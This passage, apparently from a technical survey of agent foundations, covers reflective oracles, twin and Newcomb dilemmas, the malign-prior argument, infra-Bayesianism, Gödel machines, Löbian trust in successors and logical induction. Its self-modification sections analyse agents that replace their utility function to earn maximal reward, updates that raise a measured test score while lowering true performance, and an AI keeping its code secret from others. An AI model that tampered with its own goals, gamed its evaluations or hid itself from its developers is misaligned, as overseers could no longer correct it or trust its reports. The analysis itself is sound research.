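Nachbar's argument requires a deterministic counterpart for every randomizing policy in the class, but the reflective class does not always contain one. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a policy that goes through a list of all programs. At step $t$, it queries the oracle for the action that the $t$-th program is more likely to take, and takes the other one. Every deterministic policy in the class appears on the list, and at the step for its program, the deterministic policy takes an action that the randomizing policy never takes.

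Foster and Young's theorem and the theorem about reflective agents are both true, but they cover different games. Foster and Young assume that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, while a reflective agent's class contains only games that some program with the oracle can generate. There are only countably many such programs, so a continuous draw has probability zero of producing one of their payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, because it determines where the missing probability goes and so affects what the players expect.

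### One oracle for everyone

Reflective oracles restore the grain of truth among agents with unlimited computing power, so the convergence theorem for Bayesian prediction applies to these agents again. The agents still affect one another only through actions and percepts, so the Cartesian boundary remains. They must also all consult the same oracle, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's results imply that many reflective oracles exist. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

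Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. One reflective oracle makes both drivers keep left, and another makes both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each confidently expects the other to choose the same side, and they collide. They might learn from the collision, but the theorems no longer guarantee it, because a policy that uses one oracle may lie outside the class of policies available with the other.

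The theory gives no reason to prefer one oracle over another. Designers could agree to use the same version of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's search, but its result can depend on the order of the questions and on which guesses it tries first. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption makes most sense when an agent predicts itself, because then only one agent has to choose an oracle.

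Limit-computability also gives no usable running time. At level ten, the search covers only ten questions but has about $10^{30}$ possible sets of guesses, though it may not have to examine them all. A user also cannot tell whether a later level will overturn the current answers. No program can calculate how long to wait, because that would make the oracle computable. A program could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite without randomizing, which would break the oracle's rules.

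Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect real systems to need a way to be uncertain about mathematical facts when predicting other predictors. As a step toward agents with limited computing power, the forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable oracle that answers questions only about programs with short enough running times. The post suggests that this oracle could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, but does not construct one.

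## Whether optimal choice survives copies, predictors and opponents

Reflective AIXI can learn to predict opponents as powerful as itself. But its formula, like AIXI's, treats its own action as an input, so choosing an action does not change the probability the agent assigns to each hypothesis. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, or someone who has predicted its choice, theorists who agree on every fact can still recommend different actions because they disagree about whether the choice should count as evidence.

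### Playing against a copy

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, a program plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. The two move at the same time and receive the same inputs. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by their effects. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's, so a causal agent assumes some fixed probability $q$ that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $3q$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$. Defecting is better by $1+q$, whatever $q$ is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

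*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by the results the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken them. Let $p$ be the probability that the two moves match, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating is worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p+5(1-p)=5-4p$. The agent therefore cooperates when

$$3p>5-4p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\tfrac57\approx 0.714$$

If the program is deterministic, $p$ is 1, and each copy gets 3.

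A defender of causal choice can reply that, with the other's move held fixed, each cooperator would have got 5 by defecting. A defender of evidential choice can answer that neither could have got 5, because two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs always make the same move.

The same dispute arises with a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds \$1,000, and a closed box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the closed box if it thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. A causal agent takes both boxes because the contents of the closed box are already fixed.

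Wyeth suspects that causal agents do better in Newcomb's problem than critics assume. Predicting a program usually requires running it, so the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If it considers both equally likely, taking one box has a one-half chance of causing the predictor to put in \$1,000,000 and a one-half chance of giving up \$1,000. A causal agent would then take one box. This argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. AIXI maximizes only its own rewards, so a simulated AIXI might have no reason to take one box.

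Under *functional decision theory*, proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. The theory also recommends cooperating with a copy. But applying it requires specifying what would have happened if a deterministic program had produced a different output, which is the unsolved difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem.

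AIXI's optimality theorem cannot settle the dispute because it compares policies in a fixed environment, and an environment that contains a copy of the agent changes when the agent's policy changes.

### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues combine evidential choice with Bayesian learning. Their hypotheses are *universes*, programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in joint AIXI. After history $h$, an embedded Bayesian agent that considers action $a$ expects percept $e$ with probability

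$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

where $w(\lambda\mid h,a)$ is the weight of universe $\lambda$ after both the history and the action. A causal agent would use $w(\lambda\mid h)$, the weight before the action. In a repeated game, the players in each universe choose independently once the history is fixed. The agent's action tells it something about the other player only because it does not know which universe it is in.

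Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who do not know that they are identical. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability $\alpha$ to the other player being a copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the other player's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Defecting gains 1 against an unrelated player and loses 1 against a copy, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

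Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the odds in favor of a copy start at 1 to 9, and both agents start by defecting. A copy always makes the same move, while an unrelated player matches only by chance, so every matching move is evidence for a copy. If, in each early round, half of the policies that have defected so far would now cooperate, the odds in favor of a copy double each time both players defect. They reach 8 to 9 after three rounds and 16 to 9 after four. Both agents cooperate from then on.

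This can fail if the prior gives too much weight to policies that always defect. Let $m$ be the total prior probability of policies that defect forever against a defector. Repeated defection can multiply the odds by at most $1/m$, so the agents eventually cooperate only if

$$\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m}$$

With $m=0.2$, the threshold is one sixth. Agents that start at 0.1 never get past odds of 5 to 9, and they defect forever even though they are copies.

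### What the agents converge to

A set of policies and beliefs forms an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs when the agent treats its own actions as evidence. The probability each agent assigns to any event in the course of play must also be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents reach an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium in infinitely repeated games where they see every move and know their own payoffs. The agents' beliefs must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including their own policies. They must also give every finite history a nonzero probability, so that the consequences of every action are defined. Then, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a time after which the agents' continuing policies and beliefs form an $\varepsilon$-subjective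 embedded equilibrium with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$.

The equilibrium can include cooperation between twins, which a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game cannot. But it depends on beliefs that the agents never test. If both agents are certain to cooperate, they assign defection probability zero, so their beliefs about what would follow it are undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues define these beliefs by supposing that the agents defect together with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise both cooperate, then letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. For every positive $\varepsilon$, one agent's defection implies the other's, so with the payoffs in the table above, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 3.

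We could instead give the small probability to the case in which the agent defects and the other cooperates. Defecting would then be worth 5. Both limits are consistent with everything the agents ever observe, but they lead to opposite actions. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents share the same rule for judging untried actions. That rule has to come from the designer or the circumstances. If all agents start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to such an equilibrium.

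The guarantee becomes much weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any such environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Dogmatic beliefs are enough, and evidential reasoning can make such beliefs worse, because an embedded agent may treat its deviation alone as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

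In this wider setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin by adopting the hypothesis that the environment copies its action. That hypothesis is wrong about the causes, but it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis of two identical agents. The two kinds of agent then differ mainly in how much prior probability each has reason to give to the hypothesis that leads to cooperation.

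### Why a universal prior favors similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors universes with similar agents. A program for such a universe can describe the shared parts once and use them twice. For a universe that consists of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$, they define the degree of similarity as

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior probability of the combination, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are the separate probabilities of its parts. If two policies are equally likely and the opponent always has the same one as the agent, each matching pair has probability 0.5 instead of 0.25, and $S$ is one bit. Under a universal prior, $S$ is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two parts together.

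If there are at least two actions and two percepts, then for every reference computer and every number $s$, some policy and some environment have a similarity greater than $s$. The proof uses a policy and an environment that share a long subroutine. A predictor that allows for such similarities never has a greater total loss, averaged over the agent's own prior, than one that treats the policy and the environment as unrelated.

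The theorem does not show that the prior gives copies enough weight for cooperation. Suppose two unrelated agents take 1,000 bits each to describe, while two copies take 1,050 bits together. A universe with copies then has about $2^{950}$ times the weight of a universe with one particular unrelated opponent. But there are up to $2^{1000}$ possible opponents of that length, and together they may outweigh the copy. Simplicity therefore gives copies a share of the prior that does not shrink as the agents become more complex, but whether that share is large enough for cooperation depends on the reference computer.

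The theory also makes strong assumptions. To give the agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or their own *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that averages over programs which may consult the same predictor. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not reassign missing probability arbitrarily. But it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many times they can consult the predictor per action, so they cannot plan exactly over an infinite future.

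Both devices still assume one shared oracle. A practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and nobody knows whether the benefits would then decline gradually or collapse. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge to a best response, even with a grain of truth. Their counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI, whose inventors had conjectured that it would converge for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time avoid this failure.

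### An opponent that reads the code

A copy's behavior depends on what the agent does, but an opponent with access to the agent's code can also respond to how the agent decides. Soares argues that AIXI could not learn to negotiate with such an opponent. For example, a negotiator might accept a bargain only after seeing the agent run a program that commits it to keeping its promise. AIXI cannot choose to run that program, because its only choices are the actions it sends to the environment. None of its hypotheses give the environment access to its computations, so it also could not understand why the negotiator keeps refusing.

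Wyeth first objects that nobody could read AIXI's code, because no program computes AIXI. Soares largely avoids this problem by discussing AIXItl, the version with limited computation, but then the result may depend on how one approximates AIXI. Wyeth also considers such cases very rare. Even a milder version, in which an agent avoids a long calculation because its computer would give off too much heat, seems far-fetched to him.

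People would do badly in such a negotiation too. Wyeth imagines a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. The patient cannot control individual neurons and can at best direct attention toward certain thoughts. An approximation of AIXI could have a similar ability if its designers gave it a mental workspace. An inner program would choose which computations to run there and observe their results, so some of the agent's thoughts would become ordinary actions and percepts. The agent could then learn which thoughts the negotiator rewards, although the inner program would remain outside its control.

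Wyeth's main reply distinguishes two kinds of opponent. If the opponent cares only about what the agent would do, the problem is still to choose a policy. If it uses the agent's code in some other way, Wyeth thinks the problem is one of engineering. Designers would protect the code with good security and cryptography and adapt the agent to its particular circumstances. He does not expect any clean decision theory to cover such cases.

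Yudkowsky argues that an alien superintelligence could exploit an AI with the wrong decision theory, for instance by making threats that the AI would find it rational to give in to. Wyeth answers that a superintelligent causal agent could foresee this and keep its code secret or build a successor that nobody can exploit.

These replies let designers work around the problem, but they do not extend the optimality theorem to cover it. When the machine with two buttons paid out only to programs that would never press B, the calculation that treated the machine as fixed gave the wrong policy. Secrecy would not have helped if the machine's owner had written the program. The developers of an AI system are in that position, since they have its code and can run copies of it before deciding how to use it.

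### Reasoners inside the prior

An opponent can also be part of a hypothesis. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, argues that intelligent beings inside the programs that make up the universal prior could steer its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents the core of the argument, which has five steps:

1. The universal prior gives a program weight according to its length, no matter how long it takes to run. Some short programs therefore simulate whole universes, with rules as simple as those of the Game of Life.
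2. In some of these universes, beings evolve who have goals and can plan.
3. Some of them realize that people in other universes may use the universal prior to make important decisions. They work out which universes those are likely to be and what data the people there have seen.
4. They arrange for an easily located part of their own universe to display the same data. A short program that simulates their universe and reads out that part then predicts the data correctly.
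5. At a decisive moment, they display something else to influence the decision.

In a story in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a civilization that has spread through its universe discovers that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with perhaps 22 states produces all of its physics. Its members come to believe that they live inside the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

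The argument depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose a program that predicts a camera's images directly needs 400 bits to describe the laws of physics and the camera's location. If the program that reads out the beings' display needs only 390 bits, it has 1,024 times as much weight. This ratio holds as long as the two programs make the same predictions.

If the honest program is the true one, Solomonoff induction still makes at most 400 errors, but those errors can happen at any time, and the beings may need only one. An agent that also acts may never discover the error, because it may avoid an action that the beings' program predicts will lead to disaster, and so never test the prediction.

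Critics doubt that the beings' program would be shorter. They argue that if certain data are important, there should be some simple reason for this, and a program could use that reason to produce the data without simulating anyone's plans. Defenders reply that the simplest way to pick out important data may be to run a universe and find an important decision within it. The beings can do this search themselves, so a program that only reads their display does not have to include it. The two sides disagree about whether it takes more bits to locate the data directly or to locate the beings' display. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no general method finds the length of the shortest program.

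Wyeth initially found the argument weak, partly because nobody had proved a theorem about it. He pointed out that the beings matter to a predictor only if they may be producing its data, which means it may be inside their simulation. A simulation seemed to him an unnecessary addition to ordinary physics. The simulators' plans would also be very hard to anticipate, because different simulators might intervene at different times and in different directions, and a real predictor could only approximate the prior. The longer the world followed its usual laws, the less likely an intervention would seem.

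One commenter answered the first and last of these points by imagining a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of a planet. The program for the real planet consists of the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for a simulated planet consists of the same laws, the simulating civilization's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. If these programs are about equally long, the simulations together greatly outweigh the real planet. The simulators can also stop each simulation soon after intervening and start a new one from the real planet's latest history, so the simulations' combined weight does not fall as time passes without an intervention.

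Wyeth has since changed his mind and now considers the argument plausible, but an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can keep an agent from exploring. The comparison fits an agent that never tests the beings' warning, but a well-timed error can also harm a pure predictor, which takes no actions. The argument would be much weaker under a prior that also penalized long running times, since a program has to run for a very long time before civilizations appear in it.

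### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* replaces the single prior with sets of probability distributions and has the agent plan for the worst distribution in the set. Wyeth reports that Kosoy prefers one version of infra-Bayesianism to the universal prior partly because it can produce predictors that do not believe they are special. Such a predictor would have less reason to think someone has singled it out for a simulation.

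The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a Bayesian who assumes that every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is an independent toss of a fair coin, when only a third of those bits are ones. The Bayesian gave this possibility probability zero, so no amount of data can correct the mistake. An infra-Bayesian can start with a set of distributions that includes the true one, without having to give it its own probability.

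Suppose the set allows the chance of a one to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. At each odd-numbered step, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.4 or bet on a one, which gives a reward of 1 if it wins. The Bayesian bets because it expects 0.5, but gets about 0.33 on average. The worst-case planner values the bet at 0.3 and takes the 0.4. If the true chance were 0.6, the planner would get 0.2 less per step on average than by betting.

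A precise guarantee follows directly from the worst-case rule. Let $C(\pi)$ be the set of environments that the agent considers possible if it follows policy $\pi$, and suppose that a worst environment exists for each policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy whose worst case is best. Then for every environment $\mu$ in $C(\pi^*)$,

$$V_\mu^{\pi^*}\ \ge\ \max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in C(\pi)}V_\nu^\pi$$

An agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case over a set of environments will do at least that well if the true environment is in the set. This condition is much easier to meet than a grain of truth, which requires the true environment to have positive prior probability. But a larger set also weakens the guarantee. If every policy has an environment in the set that gives it reward 0 forever, the guarantee is zero and the rule does not favor any policy.

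The set of environments can depend on the policy, so the rule also covers opponents that read the agent's program. For the code-reading machine with two buttons, each policy's set contains a single environment, so the agent correctly ignores B.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the recommended move depends on which opponents are in the set. If the set contains every possible opponent regardless of the agent's policy, cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the agent defects. If the set for each policy contains only an exact copy of the agent, cooperating guarantees 3 and defecting guarantees 1, so the agent cooperates. The designer still has to decide whether the other player's move can vary independently of the agent's.

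## Whether the guarantees survive when the agent can change its code and computing power

In the games against copies and predictors, each player kept the same program and computer throughout. A real AI system may be able to rewrite its program, copy itself onto more machines or pay for faster ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs \$1 billion today would cost about \$250,000 in six years.

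### When the machine is for sale

Bounded optimality ranks the programs that one machine can run, but it doesn't compare having one machine with having another. In the earlier example, the slow program scores 0.6 per decision on the original machine and beats the quick one. On a machine twice as fast, it would need 1.5 seconds instead of 3 and score 0.75. Suppose switching to the faster machine subtracts 3 from the agent's total score once. After that, the agent gains 0.15 per decision, so switching raises the total if more than 20 decisions are left.

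A ranking that covers every budget usually leaves some pairs of systems unranked. Sunehag ranks one system above another if the first can reach every level of performance the second can, with no more work. By this standard neither of the two programs is better, because the quick one reaches quality 0.6 after one second, when the slow one has no answer, but only the slow one ever reaches 0.9.

One reply is to treat the whole world as the machine. The designer then ranks the programs that could occupy the agent's initial memory, much as Orseau and Ring rank strings of bits on the environment's tape. The best initial program is the one whose entire future scores highest, and that future includes the computers it buys and the programs it writes for them.

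This restores a ranking, but the ranking depends on the designer's estimate of physics, markets and other people's behavior. Nobody can specify these as exactly as engineers can specify a computer's instructions and speed. The ranking also covers only initial programs. A running agent has to judge whether a particular successor on a particular computer would do better than itself, and the definition gives it no method for doing so in the time available.

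A more modest reply is to treat only the original computer as the machine and all other computers as part of the environment. The bounded-optimal program then makes the best purchases that any program on the original computer could make. But its successor runs on a different computer, so the theorem does not imply that the successor is the best program for its own hardware.

### Proving that a rewrite is worthwhile

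In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that makes such judgments itself. Its initial software has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs of computation, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function such as the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life.

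The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the current software, together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. It must prove a *target theorem* of the form

$$u(\text{switch at time }t_1)\;>\;u(\text{keep the current software at time }t_1)$$

before the machine may switch. The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. Keeping the current software includes continuing to search for other rewrites.

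Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 0.6 per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching now earns 600. If the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 0.8 per step after another 100 steps, waiting earns $50+720=770$, and the target theorem is false. If finding the better rewrite would take 700 steps, waiting earns $350+240=590$, and the machine should switch now.

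Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the utility function can be written in the formal system. Under these assumptions, any rewrite made after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal", meaning that starting it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the value of waiting already accounts for everything the searcher might find later.

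This conclusion requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can describe the wrong hardware, and a proof from them may then support a harmful rewrite. The theorem also compares a rewrite only with the alternatives this particular searcher would find. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefits it cannot prove.

A Gödel machine's initial proof search is slow because it gives each method of finding proofs time in proportion to its prior probability. If the right method has probability $2^{-50}$, the search may take about $10^{15}$ times as long as running that method alone. Unlike AIXItl, which has similar constant factors, a Gödel machine can rewrite its own searcher if it proves that this would help. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the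 maximum reward. A short proof could show that the machine should skip AIXItl's long set-up and start pressing the lever.

A rewrite can replace any of the software but cannot change the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. To justify buying a new computer, the machine would need axioms that describe that computer and its effects on future reward. The theorem therefore covers changes in computing power only if the designer has supplied correct axioms about them.

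### Trusting a successor's proofs

Before rewriting itself, an agent also has to decide whether to trust its successor's later decisions. Suppose an agent acts only if a formal system $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system. Let $S_b$ be the statement "action $b$ is safe", and let $\Box$ again stand for "$T$ proves that".

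1. The agent knows that its successor takes action $b$ only if $T$ proves $S_b$.
2. To conclude that $b$ is safe whenever the successor takes it, the agent needs to prove $\Box S_b\rightarrow S_b$.
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box S_b\rightarrow S_b$ only if it can prove $S_b$ itself. The agent can therefore approve only actions that $T$ already proves safe.
4. To trust all of $T$'s proofs, the agent would need the same step for every statement, including $0=1$. Löb's theorem would then give a proof of $0=1$, so $T$ would be inconsistent.

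The agent can check the successor's proofs one at a time, but that removes much of the benefit of a faster successor. The obstacle makes target theorems harder to prove when the new software will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs, but it does not refute Schmidhuber's theorem.

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker formal system, which the original system can prove reliable. But each generation must then use a weaker system than the last. With ten systems of decreasing strength, the tenth generation has no weaker system to give its successor.

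*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that can prove theorems but cannot act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The paper also develops a solution based on what an agent may justifiably assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in standard logics of knowledge and belief once they allow self-referential statements, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

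Reasoning with probabilities is another way to avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for properties that *tile*, meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

Many agents do have such a motive. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for \$10. After tails, it pays the agent \$100 if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth \$45 on average. But once the agent has seen heads, it gains nothing by paying. If it expects that it would then refuse, it has reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An *updateless* agent does not need the rewrite, because it follows the policy it would have committed to before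 observing anything.

Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that an updateless agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume a "fair" world, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For every policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same behavior without it and is therefore just as good.

This agent chooses its whole policy at once, so it never has to rely on a later decision. A more realistic version chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and on the second it doesn't remember the first. Two green presses earn \$10, two red presses earn \$5, and a mixture earns nothing. If it thinks its other press is green with probability $q$, pressing green is worth $10q$ and pressing red is worth $5(1-q)$, so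 it presses red when $q$ is below one third.

Demski and colleagues assume in their second theorem that such failures do not occur, and they admit that the theorem relies too heavily on this assumption. Their model also leaves out the usual reason for an agent to rewrite its code, which is to run faster. In a fair world, a faster program with the same outward behavior does no better, and the model does not penalize the agent for the time it takes to find its best action.

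### Replacing proofs with tests

In practice, developers of self-modifying systems test changes instead of proving their value. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and software for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their system selected an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. The selected agent examined its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

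The success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Changes included better editing tools and better handling of long inputs. The system also did better than two other versions, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest agent.

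Those comparisons are good evidence that self-modification and the archive both helped. But the language model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the rules for selecting parents or maintaining the archive. The experiment therefore shows improvement in the software around a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues also assume that agents that do better on coding tests are better at modifying code.

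Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also accounts for later rewrites. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on automated approval of updates to a program. It defines a gate as a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate must either accept an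 update that doesn't improve the score or reject one that does.

No gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. Random choices do not help, because if a randomized gate errs at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could work through all its possible coin tosses and adopt its more likely answer, which would always be correct. A gate can still avoid every bad update, but only by missing some good ones, as a Gödel machine with true axioms does.

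The guarantees hold again if the gate considers a finite list of updates and runs each for a fixed number of steps. It can then find an update that raises the score measured within those limits, if the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise this measured score and lower the true one. Similarly, an agent might memorize one more test answer with each update while losing the ability to solve two tasks outside the test.

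### When a perfect agent keeps its goal

An agent may correctly predict the effects of rewriting itself and still judge them by the wrong standard. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents whose every action also selects the policy or utility function for the next step. One example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface, through which a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

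Suppose the agent now earns an average of 0.6 per step by the original utility function, and would earn 0.1 after the change because it would no longer care about winning. The choice depends on which policy the agent expects to follow and which utility function it uses to judge the future:

| Agent | Expected future policy | Utility function used | Value without change | Value with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
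| Hedonistic | Current or future | Future | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Future | Current | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to keep playing as before, and it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed with a strict separation between themselves and the world are typically ignorant in this sense. Only the realistic agent has a reason not to change its utility function.

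If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts provably chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. If a new policy would act worse after some possible percept, adopting it would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it.

The theorem has several conditions:

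- The agent correctly predicts how each modification will change its behavior.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about percepts depend directly on modifications.
- The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A later policy may act badly in situations that never arise.

The theorem still allows a perfect agent to make harmless changes to itself and to manipulate its percepts. It also does not guarantee that every kind of optimality survives. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploration methods such as Thompson sampling typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring and thereby lose the long-run guarantees that depend on exploration.

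### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but drop the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent's initial choice may fall short of the best possible value by up to $\varepsilon$. They prove that by step $t$, its expected loss from having modified itself is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

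and that this bound is nearly exact in the worst case. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the highest possible value because these values are not rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The loss can grow exponentially because discounting gives distant failures little weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the agent adopts a program that works perfectly for 700 steps and then earns nothing. At the start, this reduces the value by about 0.09, within the permitted error. From step 701 onward, the agent loses the full 100. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the same relative error, a total failure can begin after 66 steps. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value at every step never loses more than $\varepsilon$ from any step onward.

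The loss from errors in the agent's knowledge does not grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, its loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ at any time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.001, that is 0.2 out of 100. An error of 0.001 in its predictions can cause a loss of up to about 18 out of 100, but this limit does not rise with time either. The agent optimizes perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standards, so it has no reason to adopt a policy that does worse by them.

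The exponential result describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that it changes its program through special actions while the usual boundary between agent and world remains. They do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. If the designer cares less about the future, the total loss from the start is still only $\varepsilon$. The danger arises when the designer cares about the long run and uses discounting only to make planning easier.

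### Learning what there is no time to prove

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), describes a program's beliefs about unsettled mathematical claims as prices in a market. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A slower process publishes proofs.

A trader is a program that chooses its trades for day $n$ in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market prices "this distant digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 0.3 for one digit after another. If a tenth of those digits are sevens, a trader gains an average of 0.2 on each share it sells. To meet the criterion, the market must learn to price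 such statements near 0.1 when no fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet this criterion. The price of each statement converges, to 1 if the statement is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market eventually gives each one a high price by the day it appears on the list, even if its proof takes much longer to find. Eventually, too, today's price for a statement, on the assumption that tomorrow's price will be above 0.8, is roughly 0.8 or more. This is a form of trust in a later self that doesn't require the proof that Löb's theorem blocks.

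The guarantee includes no deadline. A designer could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still meet the criterion. No program can calculate in general how long to wait until a price is close to its final value. Such a program could be used to separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which is impossible.

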